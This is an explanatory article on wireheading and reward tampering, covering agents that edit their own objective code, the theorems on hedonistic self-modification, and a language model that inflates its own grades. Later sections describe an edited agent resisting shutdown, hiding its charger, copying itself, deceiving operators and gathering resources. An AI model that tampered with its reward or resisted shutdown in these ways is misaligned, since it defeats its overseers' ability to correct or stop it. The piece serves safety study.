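# Wireheading through self-modification of an agent's objective function

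## What does it mean to maximise a value that a program in memory computes?

In artificial intelligence, wireheading means raising the measured value of an objective by altering the mechanism that measures it, though authors differ on exactly what the term covers. The simplest case is an agent that rewrites its own objective. An artificial agent's objective is usually stored as a program in a computer's memory, and the contents of memory can change. If the agent acts to maximise that program's output, it can succeed by replacing the program with one that always outputs the highest possible number. The designers then get a large number in memory instead of the clean floors or correct proofs they wanted. Writers on AI safety have discussed this possibility since at least 2001, but they disagree about which agents would do it and what such an agent would do next.

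### Steps, rewards and their sum

Most of the discussion uses the model of an agent from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from numerical rewards. At each time step, the agent takes an action, and the environment, meaning everything the agent acts upon, returns an observation and a number called the reward signal. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has seen so far. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, write the policy as a set of probabilities over actions, given all previous actions, observations and rewards.

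A good policy collects a lot of reward over time and not merely at the next step. The usual measure of "a lot" is a discounted sum:

G = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + γ³ r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at the next step, r₂ the reward at the step after it, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes rewards count for less the later they arrive. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps later counts for about 35 per cent of the same reward now, and an agent that receives 1 at every step for ever has a sum of exactly 10. Without the discount, that sum would be infinite, and so would the sum for an agent that received 0.5 at every step, which makes the two hard to compare. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) avoid infinite sums by having their agents act for a finite number of steps, and they add up the rewards without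 a discount. Either way, the agent cannot be certain what will happen, so it maximises the expected sum, which is the average over possible futures weighted by their probability.

A utility function is more general than a reward signal. It scores possible histories or states of the world, and the score need not arrive as a stream of numbers. For example, it could score a year in the life of a house by the number of days the kitchen floor was clean. The discounted sum of rewards also scores a history, so a reward signal is a special case of utility. "Objective function" means whatever function the agent maximises, whether reward or utility.

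### A cleaning robot with its reward in RAM

Majha and colleagues imagine a cleaning agent that receives more reward when it observes less dirt, with the reward stored in the agent's own memory. Suppose the agent is a robot with a camera pointed at the floor and a routine named get_reward() in its RAM, the working memory that a processor can both read and write. The routine returns the share of the visible floor that looks clean, as a number between 0 and 1.

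In one cycle, the camera captures a frame, and its driver copies it into memory as a grid of pixel values. The processor jumps to the address where get_reward() begins and runs the instructions stored there. Those instructions count the pixels whose colour matches dirt (8 per cent of the frame), subtract that share from 1 and store the result, 0.92, in a memory cell. The planner, a separate program, reads the cell, compares 0.92 with the reward it had predicted and corrects its model of which actions lead to which rewards. It then chooses the available move with the largest predicted discounted sum of rewards and sends a command to the wheels. The robot rolls forward, and the camera captures the next frame.

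This robot pursues reward because its designers built the planner to do so. Researchers disagree about whether an agent merely trained with rewards would come to pursue them.

Everitt and colleagues call a routine like this the implemented reward function, and note that it is typically a program running on a nearby computer. It is part of a larger reward process, which also includes the mechanism that collects sensory data for the function and, in some designs, a way for the user to update the function later. They distinguish it from the intended reward function, which is the function the designers wanted to implement. The two can differ even when nothing misbehaves. The robot's owner wants a clean house, but the routine measures the colour of pixels, and the camera never records the dust under the sofa.

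### The function and the bytes

The word "function" has two different meanings here. In mathematics, a function is a fixed pairing of inputs with outputs. Suppose f maps each camera frame to the fraction of its pixels that are clean. f has no location in memory and no physical properties, so nobody can damage it. A programmer can choose a different function, but doing so does not change f.

get_reward() is a physical object. It is a few hundred bytes at some address, and the bytes are patterns of electric charge in a chip. Heat can flip a bit. A bug in the camera driver can write a frame past the end of its allotted space and over the routine's instructions. And the robot's own planner, if it has write access to that address, can put other instructions there. In each of these cases the robot goes on calling the same name at the same address, and a different function answers the call. Nor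 does the memory cell hold the result below 1. A cell that stores 0.92 in the usual 32-bit format could store a million in the same 32 bits; only the arithmetic inside the routine keeps the output in range.

A standard model of reinforcement learning has one reward function, which never changes. Everitt and colleagues instead write the reward at step t as R(S; Θ), where S is the state of the world and Θ is a parameter that determines which reward function applies. One value of Θ represents the intended function, and another represents the implemented function. The latter has a time index because the program can change between steps. For the robot, Θ is the bytes stored at get_reward()'s address.

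The instruction "maximise get_reward()" is ambiguous. It can mean bringing about camera frames that score highly under the pairing the routine computes today, or bringing about high return values from whatever instructions occupy the routine's address when the call is made. While the bytes at that address stay the same, both readings lead to the same vacuuming, and a designer who watched the robot for a year might have no way to tell which one the planner follows. The readings lead to different behaviour only when the robot's options include an action that changes those bytes.

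### Why the textbook agent cannot reach its own reward

The ambiguity is easy to miss because it does not arise in the standard theory. The best-known theoretical model of a reward maximiser is computer scientist Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which has unlimited computing power. It considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected sum of future reward. It acts through one fixed channel and receives observations and rewards through another.

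Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call agents of this kind dualistic and give the example of Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can treat the game as a function from button presses to pixels and search for the presses that score best. He never has to think about his own brain, because it is not in the game and no move in the game can alter it. AIXI could not be inside any environment it considers, because a computer could run all of those environments and no computer could run AIXI.

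A real machine is like Demski and Garrabrant's other character, Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her, so she can reason about those parts and change them. They therefore ask how she can be sure she won't modify her original goals in undesirable ways. The robot's RAM is likewise in the same room as the dirt, so a complete description of that room would include the bytes of get_reward() as well as the state of the carpet.

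Majha and colleagues take the step from Alexei to Emmy in stages, with agents they call partially embedded. They start from AIXI, draw a causal graph, and move one component at a time into the environment. The agent's action is meant to change the state of the world, which then determines the reward. Once the reward signal is part of the environment, the graph gains an arrow from the action directly to the signal. Once the reward function is also part of the environment, the graph gains an arrow from the action to the function. In the robot, these arrows correspond to two different edits. It could overwrite the cell that holds 0.92, but would have to do so again each time get_reward() ran, or it could overwrite get_reward() once, and the new routine would fill the cell from then on.

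The robot could make either edit in the physical setting, a possibility that AIXI's formalism leaves out. But the setting does not by itself give the robot a reason to make either one.

### Rats, novels and the word "wirehead"

The term "wireheading" comes from a laboratory accident. In 1953 James Olds, a psychologist with more training in theory than in experiment, came to McGill University to work under Donald Hebb. *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999) recounts that a graduate student named Peter Milner taught him to implant electrodes and to stimulate and record through them. Olds was aiming for a midbrain system that was popular with researchers at the time, but in one rat the electrode missed. The rat kept returning to the corner of the box where it had last felt the current.

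Olds then withheld food from the rat for 24 hours and put it on a T-shaped track with mash at the end of each arm. The rat received the stimulus at a point halfway down the right arm. It learned to run to that point and stop there, and it never went on to the food. The first rat placed in a box with a lever that switched on the current pressed it about once every five seconds. When the experimenter cut the current, the rat pressed about seven more times and fell asleep. Olds and Milner published the finding in December 1954 in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*.

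Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, later reported rates as high as 7,000 presses an hour at the most sensitive sites. He also made rats cross a grid that gave their feet increasingly painful shocks. Well-fed rats running for brain stimulation tolerated far more pain than rats running for food after a day without it. His further experiments suggested that the current was exciting cells that normally mediate the effects of ordinary rewards such as food and sex. The rat is a good model for the machine because the electrode was a shorter route than eating to activity in those cells.

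Olds's 1958 record of rats stimulating their own brains is less extreme than some later retellings. Yampolskiy writes in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* that self-stimulation completely displaced the rat's interest in sex, sleep, food and water and led to its premature death. Olds recorded that one rat with continuous access pressed the lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. The behaviour also depended on where the electrode was. Animals with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept pressing for as long as they physically could, while those with electrodes further forward in the brain slowed down considerably when they had the lever all day, which Olds took for genuine satiation. It also matters for the analogy that experimenters implanted the rats' electrodes, whereas a robot that edits get_reward() would have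 to find the routine and do the rewiring itself.

In the novelist Larry Niven's stories, from 1969 on, a wirehead is someone with an implant that feeds current to the pleasure centres of the brain, and wireheads tend to die of neglecting everything else. Boing Boing's *Wireheading* (2020) derives the AI term from Niven, whereas Yampolskiy traces it to Olds and Milner. Both can be right, since Niven explains wireheads in his stories by reference to experiments on rats. By June 2001 the word was also being used in writing about machines. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length treatment of how to design benevolent AI, has a section headed "Wireheading 2".

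### Hacking, tampering and self-modification

Three related terms overlap with wireheading and with one another. Reward hacking, the broadest, covers every case in which an agent gains reward in a way its designers did not intend. Majha and colleagues cite a program that was meant to win a boat race but learned to circle one spot, where it could collect a reward repeatedly without finishing. The program did not alter the scoring code, which worked as written.

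Reward tampering is inappropriate influence by the agent on the process that produces its reward, which includes the reward function, its inputs and any feedback that trains it. Everitt and colleagues exclude cases like the boat, where the agent exploits a badly chosen function without interfering with it. They give an example of tampering that they call partially real. Some versions of *Super Mario* contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular sequences of moves in the game, but an agent capable enough to use the bug to set its own score is hypothetical.

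Self-modification is any action by which an agent changes its own program, including its policy or its objective function. Yampolskiy describes a system that uses access to its source code to change its reward function, so that an action that used to earn one point earns a million. This is both self-modification and tampering, but the two don't always occur together. If the robot rewrote its route-finding code to run faster, it would modify itself without changing its reward function. Editing get_reward() in the robot's own RAM is both self-modification and tampering. If get_reward() ran on a separate server, editing it would still be tampering, but it would be self-modification only if the server were part of the robot.

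## Why would rewriting the program count as success?

The cleaning robot can overwrite get_reward(), but it will do so only if its planner ranks a plan that includes the edit above a plan of honest cleaning. Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, argued that a capable reward maximiser would rank the edit higher. Suppose the designers know how to estimate, from what the agent observes, how good a situation is. They put that calculation in a box and wire the box to an agent like AIXI, so that the agent's reward is whatever the box outputs. While the agent knows little about the box, it can raise its reward only by improving the situation. Once it learns that it can alter or remove the box, it will do so if that yields more reward than improving the situation.

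Dewey acknowledged that such an agent may learn to serve human goals when doing so brings high rewards. He objected that the agent ranks possible futures only by the rewards they contain. It would therefore prefer a filthy house with a reward of 1 to a clean house with a reward of 0.6.

In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch makes the same point with the example of a man called Bob, who rewards an agent by pushing a button. A clever enough agent could threaten Bob, deceive him or find someone to replace him. Replacing Bob with a small box that computes the reward and shows it on a screen doesn't help much, because the agent might reprogram the box. Heinisch pictures the agent as making bars on a screen as tall as possible, with no way to connect the bars to anything in the world. She adds that you probably wouldn't blame it, since people try to game systems all the time.

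### The premises

The argument depends on four premises:

1. The agent plans. It predicts what would follow from each course of action and picks the one with the best-scoring prediction.
2. It knows that the program exists, can reach it and knows what an edit would do.
3. It scores each step of a predicted future by what the program installed at that step will output.
4. Nothing else in the score counts against the edit.

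Under these conditions, the planner compares a future in which get_reward() goes on counting dirty pixels with one in which it returns 1 every time. It predicts more reward in the second, so it chooses the edit, just as it would choose a shorter route to the kitchen.

The edit must also gain more reward than it loses, so honest work must yield less than the maximum reward, and the edit must not take too long or fail too often. The simplest case to start with is an edit that loses no reward.

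### Choosing a utility function as part of an action

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into a theorem. In the usual model, an action affects only the environment. In theirs, each action has two parts: something the agent does in the world, such as rolling forward, and the utility function that the agent will have at the next step. At time t, the agent chooses a pair:

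aₜ = (world action, uₜ₊₁)

The agent can leave itself unchanged by picking the utility function it already has, so that uₜ₊₁ = uₜ. Every utility function in the model takes the history so far of the agent's observations and its actions in the world, and returns a number between 0 and 1.

An agent can bring about any change in its behaviour by changing its utility function. For any policy, there is a utility function that returns 1 when the latest action is the one the policy would have chosen, and 0 otherwise. An agent with that function does best by following the policy, at least while it makes no further edits.

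Whether the agent wants to change its goal depends on which function it uses to judge the future. Everitt and colleagues define a hedonistic agent as one that scores each future step by whatever utility function will be installed at that step. After a history h, it gives the action aₜ the value

Q(h, aₜ) = E[ uₜ₊₁(h′) + γ V(h′) ]

Here h′ is the history with the new action and observation added, E is the average over the observations the agent thinks possible, and V(h′) is the value of continuing from h′, calculated in the same way. The action is scored by uₜ₊₁, the function it installs, so an agent of this kind chooses how its action is scored when it chooses the action.

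Theorem 14 of the paper concerns a function u′ that returns 1 for every history, the mathematical counterpart of a program that consists of "return 1". Take the policy that installs u′ at every step and does anything whatever in the world. By the hedonistic measure, no other policy does better, whatever has happened so far. The proof is short. Since u′ scores every step, the value of this policy is

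1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = 1/(1 − γ)

No utility function in the model can return more than 1, so no policy can have a higher value than one that gets a utility of 1 at every time step. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, that maximum value is 10.

The theorem leaves the world action open, so vacuuming and driving into a wall are equally good once u′ is in place. It also allows ties, since an agent that could earn 1 at every step without the edit would gain nothing from making it. The definition calculates the future as though the original policy kept choosing the actions after the edit, whereas a new utility function would bring a new policy. But Everitt and colleagues note that an equivalent theorem holds when the calculation allows for the new policy.

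A more recent result on a related problem rules out ties. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) consider an agent that can interfere with how its work is measured but does not rewrite its own utility function. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that a manipulating action is available in every state and always brings an expected reward of 1, and that honest actions bring at most r < 1. An agent that always manipulates gets an expected total discounted reward of 1/(1 − γ). An agent that takes one honest action first and then does as well as it can gets at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − r, which is positive, so under these assumptions even one honest step lowers the agent's expected total reward.

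### A command typed into a chess game

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the model with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. The agent submits moves as strings such as "Knight F3" and receives a description of the board and a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. Its initial utility function returns that reward. The designer expects the agent to use its general intelligence to find good moves. Instead, it uses a bug in the interface to submit the command setAgentUtility("return 1") in place of a move. After that, its utility is 1 whatever happens on the board, and its only remaining concern is that somebody might change the function back.

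The command doesn't change the chess program. If the agent loses its next game, the interface will still send a low reward, but the agent's utility function will no longer depend on it. Everitt and colleagues call this hedonistic self-modification. They reserve "wireheading" for an agent that subverts the rewards or evidence it receives from outside, for instance by making the chess program report wins that never happened. But Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, observe that people sometimes also use the word for influencing the reward function.

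The chess agent need not believe anything false when it edits itself. In the 2016 model, the agent's beliefs about what it will observe do not depend on its edits, so it can predict the opponent's reply as accurately after an edit as before. Likewise, the robot could correctly predict that after the edit the kitchen floor would be filthy and the memory cell would hold a 1. The designers built it to make the number in that cell high. By that measure the edit is the best plan available, and a hedonistic robot would be making a mistake if it chose a lower-scoring plan.

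The designers use a different measure. Everitt and colleagues define an agent's performance as the expected discounted sum of its original utility function over the future that its choices actually lead to. If the robot edits get_reward() without penalty and then parks facing a patch of floor covered in dirt, its hedonistic value is 10 and its performance is 0. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the optimal policy may pair the edit with any world action.

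### What the edit is worth to the robot

In Theorem 14, the edit takes no extra step. The agent installs the new function with the same action that moves it through the world, and the new function scores that step. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent can make any modification at any time and knows what each one does, and they acknowledge that this overestimates its abilities. The overestimate is a sensible precaution for their main purpose, which was to find a kind of agent that would refrain from harmful edits even if it could make all of them, since such an agent would also refrain if it had fewer opportunities. But it limits what Theorem 14 implies about less capable agents. A hedonistic agent that would make an immediate edit with a known result might not attempt a slow and risky one if it were less capable.

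Heinisch worked out when an agent of this kind would accept a loss. Her "Agent 2" maximises the utility it will experience at every step, as measured by the utility function it has at that step. She offers it the Simpleton Gambit, devised by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, in which the agent gets maximal utility if it agrees to become a simpleton that takes the same default action forever. Agent 2 accepts exactly when its immediate loss, measured by its present function, is smaller than its later gain from always having maximal utility. Heinisch compares it to people who choose bliss over the power to get things done, especially when they were unlikely to get much done anyway.

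Suppose honest cleaning gives the robot a reward of 0.6 per step, because the house gets dirty about as fast as the robot can clean it. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, cleaning forever is worth 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6. Suppose also that the edit takes two steps, during which the robot gets no reward, and that the new routine then returns 1 per step forever. Those rewards would be worth 10 if they began immediately, but the two-step delay reduces their value to 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. This is still more than 6, so the robot makes the edit.

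A slower edit is worth less:

| Steps without reward | Value of the edit | Value of cleaning | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 6 | edit |
| 2 | 8.10 | 6 | edit |
| 4 | 6.56 | 6 | edit |
| 5 | 5.90 | 6 | clean |

In general, an edit that loses n steps of reward is worth making when γⁿ is greater than the honest reward per step. A more patient robot will therefore accept a longer delay. With γ at 0.99, an edit that loses 50 steps is still worth making.

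A robot that cleans better has less to gain from rewriting its program. If the robot could keep its reward at 0.92, the figure from the single camera frame described earlier, honest cleaning would be worth 9.2, and an edit that took even one step would be worth only 9. This robot would go on vacuuming, although it satisfies all four premises. But that depends on the new routine returning no more than 1. The memory cell can hold a million, and if the planner counts that number as reward, an edit that takes two steps is worth 8.1 million. Even with γ at 0.9, the robot that earns 0.6 a step would then accept 135 steps without reward to make the edit. Theorem 14 avoids this problem by restricting every utility function to the range from 0 to 1, but a real program might not have that restriction.

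Risk, like delay, makes the edit less attractive. Suppose the two-step edit might fail, and that failure leaves the robot with no further reward, perhaps because the owner notices and switches it off. The edit is then worth 8.1 multiplied by its chance of success, so the robot needs a chance above about 74 per cent. If failure merely wastes the two steps and the robot can go back to cleaning, a failed attempt is still worth 0.81 × 6 = 4.86, and a chance above about 35 per cent is enough. An owner who checks the code and acts on what she finds can therefore deter this robot without making the edit impossible, unless the robot is confident of success.

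### Removing the premises

An agent with γ at 0 cares only about the next step, so it would never give up a step of reward to make an edit. With two lost steps and 0.6 for honest cleaning, the robot makes the edit only if γ is above about 0.775. But short-sightedness doesn't prevent an edit that raises reward immediately, and Africa and Ting's proof holds even when γ is 0.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) discusses such short-sightedness, or myopia, as one of several possible solutions, and raises concerns about each. Some of the others weaken the first premise differently, by giving up the search for the best-scoring plan. An imitation learner does what a human demonstrator would do, and a person showing a robot how to vacuum does not usually modify its firmware. A quantilizer picks at random from the better part of a range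 of ordinary actions, so it will seldom choose a plan as unusual as rewriting its own reward function, but it will also miss unusual plans that are good.

An agent that doesn't plan can't follow the reasoning in the argument, but it can still reach the same outcome by trial and error. Africa and Ting trained two small language models with an algorithm that makes an output more probable if it received more reward than recent outputs did. In one condition, the model answered a question and then graded its own answer between 0 and 1, and that grade was the reward. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles in this condition, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy was about 0.05. When the reward came from an external measure, its accuracy was about 0.20. The algorithm did not require either model to work out in advance that high grades would bring more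 reward, and each model could raise its reward in any round by giving a higher number. Foresight matters much more for an edit to code, because a robot that tried things at random would be very unlikely to write working instructions to the right address.

The second premise combines access with knowledge. In their later paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its reward. They use causal diagrams to look for such goals. If no chain of arrows leads from the agent's actions through the reward function to the reward, the agent has no instrumental goal to change the function. If there is a chain, the agent may still have no such goal, because an arrow shows only that one thing may influence another. The influence might be absent in practice, or it might lower the reward.

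If get_reward() is in read-only memory, every plan open to the robot leads to a future with the same routine, so maximising the routine's output means cleaning again, or at least showing the camera clean-looking floors. This protection fails if the robot can find another way to change the routine. In the 2016 paper, Everitt and colleagues mention a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a computer terminal to patch its own code. They expect it would be hard to stop a highly intelligent agent from finding some such method, and they regard an agent that does not want to make the edit as the more robust solution.

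A robot that can edit get_reward() but doesn't know about it has no reason to edit it. If the robot's model of the world doesn't include the function, no plan it considers will involve changing it. Heinisch points out that AIXI's separation from its environment may make it hard for the agent to predict the effects of its actions. Not knowing where its code is doesn't make a robot safe, though, because it can still damage the code by accident.

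The third premise, about which program scores the future, is the most specific to this argument. Suppose the robot instead scores each predicted camera frame with today's version of get_reward(). After the edit it would have no reason to clean, so it predicts frames that are, say, 20 per cent clean. Today's version gives those frames 0.2 each, so the plan that looked worth 8.1 is now worth only 1.62, against 6 for cleaning. The robot has the same knowledge and access as before, but it leaves the routine alone. Only some agents that judge the future by their present function foresee how an edit would change what they do later.

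A designer can adopt the third premise without noticing. If the reward function can change, the usual sum of rewards calculates the reward at step 50 with whatever function is in force at step 50. In the 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues trace the incentive to influence the function to this calculation, because doing so can yield more reward than improving the rest of the world. An agent might also infer the premise. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that receives a large reward when something about the world satisfies its designers, and must work out what satisfied them. It may conclude that they were satisfied by the reward being sent, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

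Everitt and colleagues exclude penalties for self-modification from the 2016 model by assuming that utility functions cannot depend on the agent's modifications. They point out that dropping this assumption and punishing every edit would be an easy way to prevent dangerous ones. But some edits are useful, such as one that speeds up a calculation without changing what the agent does, and they think it may be hard to write a utility function that permits only the useful ones.

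With a hedonistic agent, it is also hard to decide where to put the penalty. In the model, the new function scores the step on which the agent installs it, so a penalty written into the old function never applies. The robot's edit is slower, and the old get_reward() still runs during the first of the two lost steps. If it detected the edit then and could return a negative number, any penalty greater than 2.1 would be enough, because it would lower the edit's value from 8.1 to below 6. If the new routine could return a million, the penalty would have to exceed 8 million, and it would still work only if the robot couldn't disable it before making the edit.

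## Would the agent be harmless once it had rewritten the program?

Once the cleaning robot has made the edit, get_reward() returns 1 whatever the camera records. On one view, the robot would then do nothing in particular. *Artificial intelligence wireheading*, an online forum question, asks why a superintelligent agent wouldn't just increase its own reward number in a loop. The questioner expects such an agent to "brick" itself, meaning it would stop responding to commands and lose interest in everything else. If that's right, a hackable reward is a safeguard, because a system would disable itself before it became dangerous.

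The opposing view is that the robot would still be dangerous, because its planner maximises a sum over many steps. Each step adds 1 only while the machine is running and the new routine is in place, so the robot can increase the total by preventing its owner from restoring the old code or its battery from failing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that the best policy for a reward maximiser would include stopping people from switching it off or undoing the tampering. It might seek control over much of the economy to secure electricity and spare parts. The paper adds that such an agent would have reason to delay the edit and deceive its operators until it had a workable plan to take over, so the danger would begin before any tampering.

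### An agent that only tries to survive

Ring and Orseau gave a formal argument for the second view in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). Their agent has a "delusion box", a device that can alter its observations and rewards before it receives them. The agent's program is stored in the environment, which can overwrite it. An infinitely fast outside computer runs whatever program is stored there. At each step, the agent chooses an action in the world, a setting for the device and the program that will run next.

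Ring and Orseau compare this reward maximiser with a survival agent, whose utility is 1 when its stored program is identical to the one it started with and 0 otherwise. Both agents add up their scores over the same fixed number of future steps. According to Statement 6 of the paper, the optimal reward maximiser acts exactly like the optimal survival agent, given some special conditions:

- Only two programs can ever occupy the memory: the original agent and a simpleton like the one in the Simpleton Gambit, which here makes the device report a reward of 0.
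- The device can replace the reward while still letting through information about the world, including the true reward.
- The agent already knows how its environment works, so it has nothing to learn.

The proof shows that the two utility functions always agree. If the original program is intact, the reward is 1, because the program is optimal and so sets the device to report 1. Conversely, if the reward is 1, the original program must be intact, because the simpleton only ever gets 0. The two agents therefore give every possible future the same score and choose the same actions.

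The second half of the proof depends on the simpleton. If the memory could also hold a ten-line program that only set the device to 1, the reward could be 1 without the original program. The reward maximiser would then accept being replaced if the short program could maintain the reward for as long as the original could, but a survival agent would not. The exact equivalence therefore fails outside the special case, though the reward maximiser would still need something to protect its supply of reward.

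The condition about information matters because an agent has to detect threats to avoid them. Ring and Orseau also consider an agent that gets utility from predicting its observations correctly. It can do this perfectly by having the device show it something predictable, but then it can't see the world. To survive longer, it has to observe the world and so make some wrong predictions. Ring and Orseau suggest that an agent with a fixed goal might first look for a safe state in which to use the device, perhaps by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

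Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", not theorems, but they think that Statement 6 has a more general meaning, and that real reward maximisers with such a device could behave precisely like survival agents under reasonable circumstances. An agent can try to survive without being aggressive, however. In one of their examples, the environment deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent tries a certain action. Once the survival agent considers this pattern likely enough, it never tries the action again, so it would not find out if the action had become safe.

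Everitt and colleagues allow for both possibilities in their 2016 paper on self-modification. In their worst case, a hedonistic agent that has given itself maximum utility cares only about surviving to enjoy it, and could be hard to stop. They point out that computer viruses are already very simple survival agents. In a more benign case, the agent doesn't care whether anyone shuts it down. They don't settle exactly when each outcome would occur, but much depends on how the agent adds up its future rewards.

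### How much the future counts

Suppose the edited robot receives 1 at each step, and that after each step there is a probability p that somebody shuts it down for good. If it scores 0 when it is off, its expected discounted sum is

1 + γ(1 − p) + γ²(1 − p)² + … = 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p))

The robot can raise this value by lowering p, for instance by hiding its charger or copying its program to another machine. The last column of the table below gives the largest chance of immediate shutdown that the robot would accept in one attempt to cut its risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent a step. The figures are for an attempt that takes no time and ends all future reward if it fails.

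| Discount factor γ | Value at 1% risk | Value at 0.1% risk | Largest acceptable chance of immediate shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 45% |
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 7% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

With γ at 0.99, the robot would accept an almost even chance of being destroyed to make itself safer afterwards, but with γ at 0.9 it would accept only a small chance. A low discount factor doesn't by itself make the robot passive, though. Before the edit, hiding the charger took time away from cleaning. The edited robot gets a reward of 1 per step whatever it does, so it loses no reward by hiding the charger. A perfect maximiser would hide it even if that only raised its expected discounted reward from 9.2 to 9.9. The incentive disappears completely only when γ is 0.

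Designers might try to limit how far ahead the agent plans by dividing its work into episodes and giving it no credit for reward in later ones. *Existential Indifference* (2026), a preprint on building AI systems that don't try to preserve themselves, argues that an agent trained this way has no instrumental reason to make sure it is present in future episodes. But a robot with 1,000 steps left in the current episode could still gain by preventing a shutdown at step 10. It might also gain by editing the code that ends the episode, if it had access to that code.

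The forum post *Wireheading as containment* proposes a more extreme limit, an agent that has no concept of a next moment and so could neither plan nor protect itself. The post concedes that there is no clear way to build one on existing hardware. Making the present moment seem longer to the agent would worsen the problem, because the agent would still have a next moment to protect and would value it more.

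Even an agent with a long horizon may not be able to do much about shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines the argument that agents with many different goals would try to preserve themselves, and finds that it needs substantial further assumptions to support a prediction of catastrophe. Self-preservation might serve one of an agent's goals but not its goals taken together. The argument must also show that agents would avoid shutdown in situations where their acts would lead to existential catastrophe. The difference between serving one goal and serving all of them is small for the edited robot, since its score depends only on continued reward. But its ability to resist shutdown still depends on its situation, and a robot vacuum that prefers to stay on may be able to do no more than hide under the sofa.

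### What the agent scores when it is off

The table assumes that the robot scores 0 when it is off, but with the same edit, that score depends on how the planner evaluates being off. The constant function in Theorem 14 gives 1 to every history. If the planner treats a future of blank observations as a history like any other, being off also earns 1 per step, and the agent has no reason to resist shutdown. If the planner counts only numbers that a running program has returned, being off earns 0.

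*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) analyses how AIXI and related agents treat death, defined as receiving no more observations or rewards and taking no more actions. It proves that, for an agent that maximises expected reward, dying is equivalent to entering a permanent state with a reward of 0. The zero follows from adding up rewards only over futures in which the agent still receives them, so nobody has to program it in.

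The agent's behaviour therefore depends on the range of possible rewards. If rewards are never negative, an agent that knows its environment avoids certain immediate death whenever an option worth more than 0 is available. If all rewards are negative, the same agent chooses certain death whenever it can. Subtracting 1 from every reward can thus turn an agent that preserves itself into one that seeks death, whereas in the standard model it doesn't affect behaviour.

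A reward range from −1 to 0 would help, because the edited robot would have nothing to gain from staying on. Its new routine would return the maximum reward of 0, the same as being off. But a robot that cleaned without editing its program would now earn about −0.4 per step instead of 0.6, so it would do better to switch itself off than to clean. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using a preference for death as a tripwire, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk.

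An agent that expects to score nothing after death might also refuse an edit that would kill it. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) discusses whether a hypothetical humanoid robot run by AIXI would take drugs, meaning hack its reward system. The paper answers "likely no", because death would make the long-term reward small, though it refers readers to Ring and Orseau on the point. This reason applies only to edits that leave the agent unable to look after itself.

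A learning agent may also misjudge its risk of dying. Martin and colleagues show that AIXI's estimate of this risk, on the course of action it follows, tends towards zero even when the true risk does not, because AIXI can only observe that it has survived. If the robot came to believe that its risk was already zero, it would see no benefit in reducing it. This result casts some doubt on Ring and Orseau's expectation that a learning agent would end up behaving like an optimal one that knows its environment, although AIXI may go on believing that actions it has never tried would be fatal.

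### How high the number can go

If the number has a cap, then once the robot reaches it, the only improvement left is to keep the number there for longer. The size of the cap doesn't affect what chances of shutdown the robot would accept, as long as being off is still worth 0. Raising the cap from 1 to a million, for example, just multiplies every value in the table by a million.

If the reward can grow with the available memory, the robot also has a reason to acquire more memory. A whole number stored in n bits can be as large as 2ⁿ − 1, so each extra bit roughly doubles the maximum. Suppose the robot can add one bit per step. With γ at 0.9, the discounted reward grows by a factor of about 1.8 at each step, so later rewards count for more than earlier ones despite the discount. The same holds for any γ above one half if the risk of shutdown is negligible. Memory can't grow forever, but until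 it reaches a limit, the robot benefits from acquiring more chips and the electricity to run them. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes a more general danger called infrastructure profusion, in which an AI pursuing some goal diverts most resources to infrastructure at people's expense.

The usual 32-bit format for decimals also has a code for infinity. If the planner accepts it as a reward, any plan with even a tiny chance of receiving it has an infinite expected value. The planner then can't rank a plan with a 0.1 per cent risk of shutdown above one with a 1 per cent risk. The robot might sit still or do something destructive, depending on how its software breaks ties.

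### The safety-valve debate

Contributors to the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, debated the safety-valve idea in 2019. The idea drew on a quip credited to the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach and known as the Lebowski theorem: a superintelligent AI won't take on anything harder than hacking its own reward. The proposal added the argument that a system has to become superintelligent gradually during training, and that if it finds an easy way to hack its reward early on, it has no reason to develop further. On this argument, safety research that blocks the easy hacks might let systems grow until they can break the harder safeguards, so moderate progress in safety could be more dangerous than very little.

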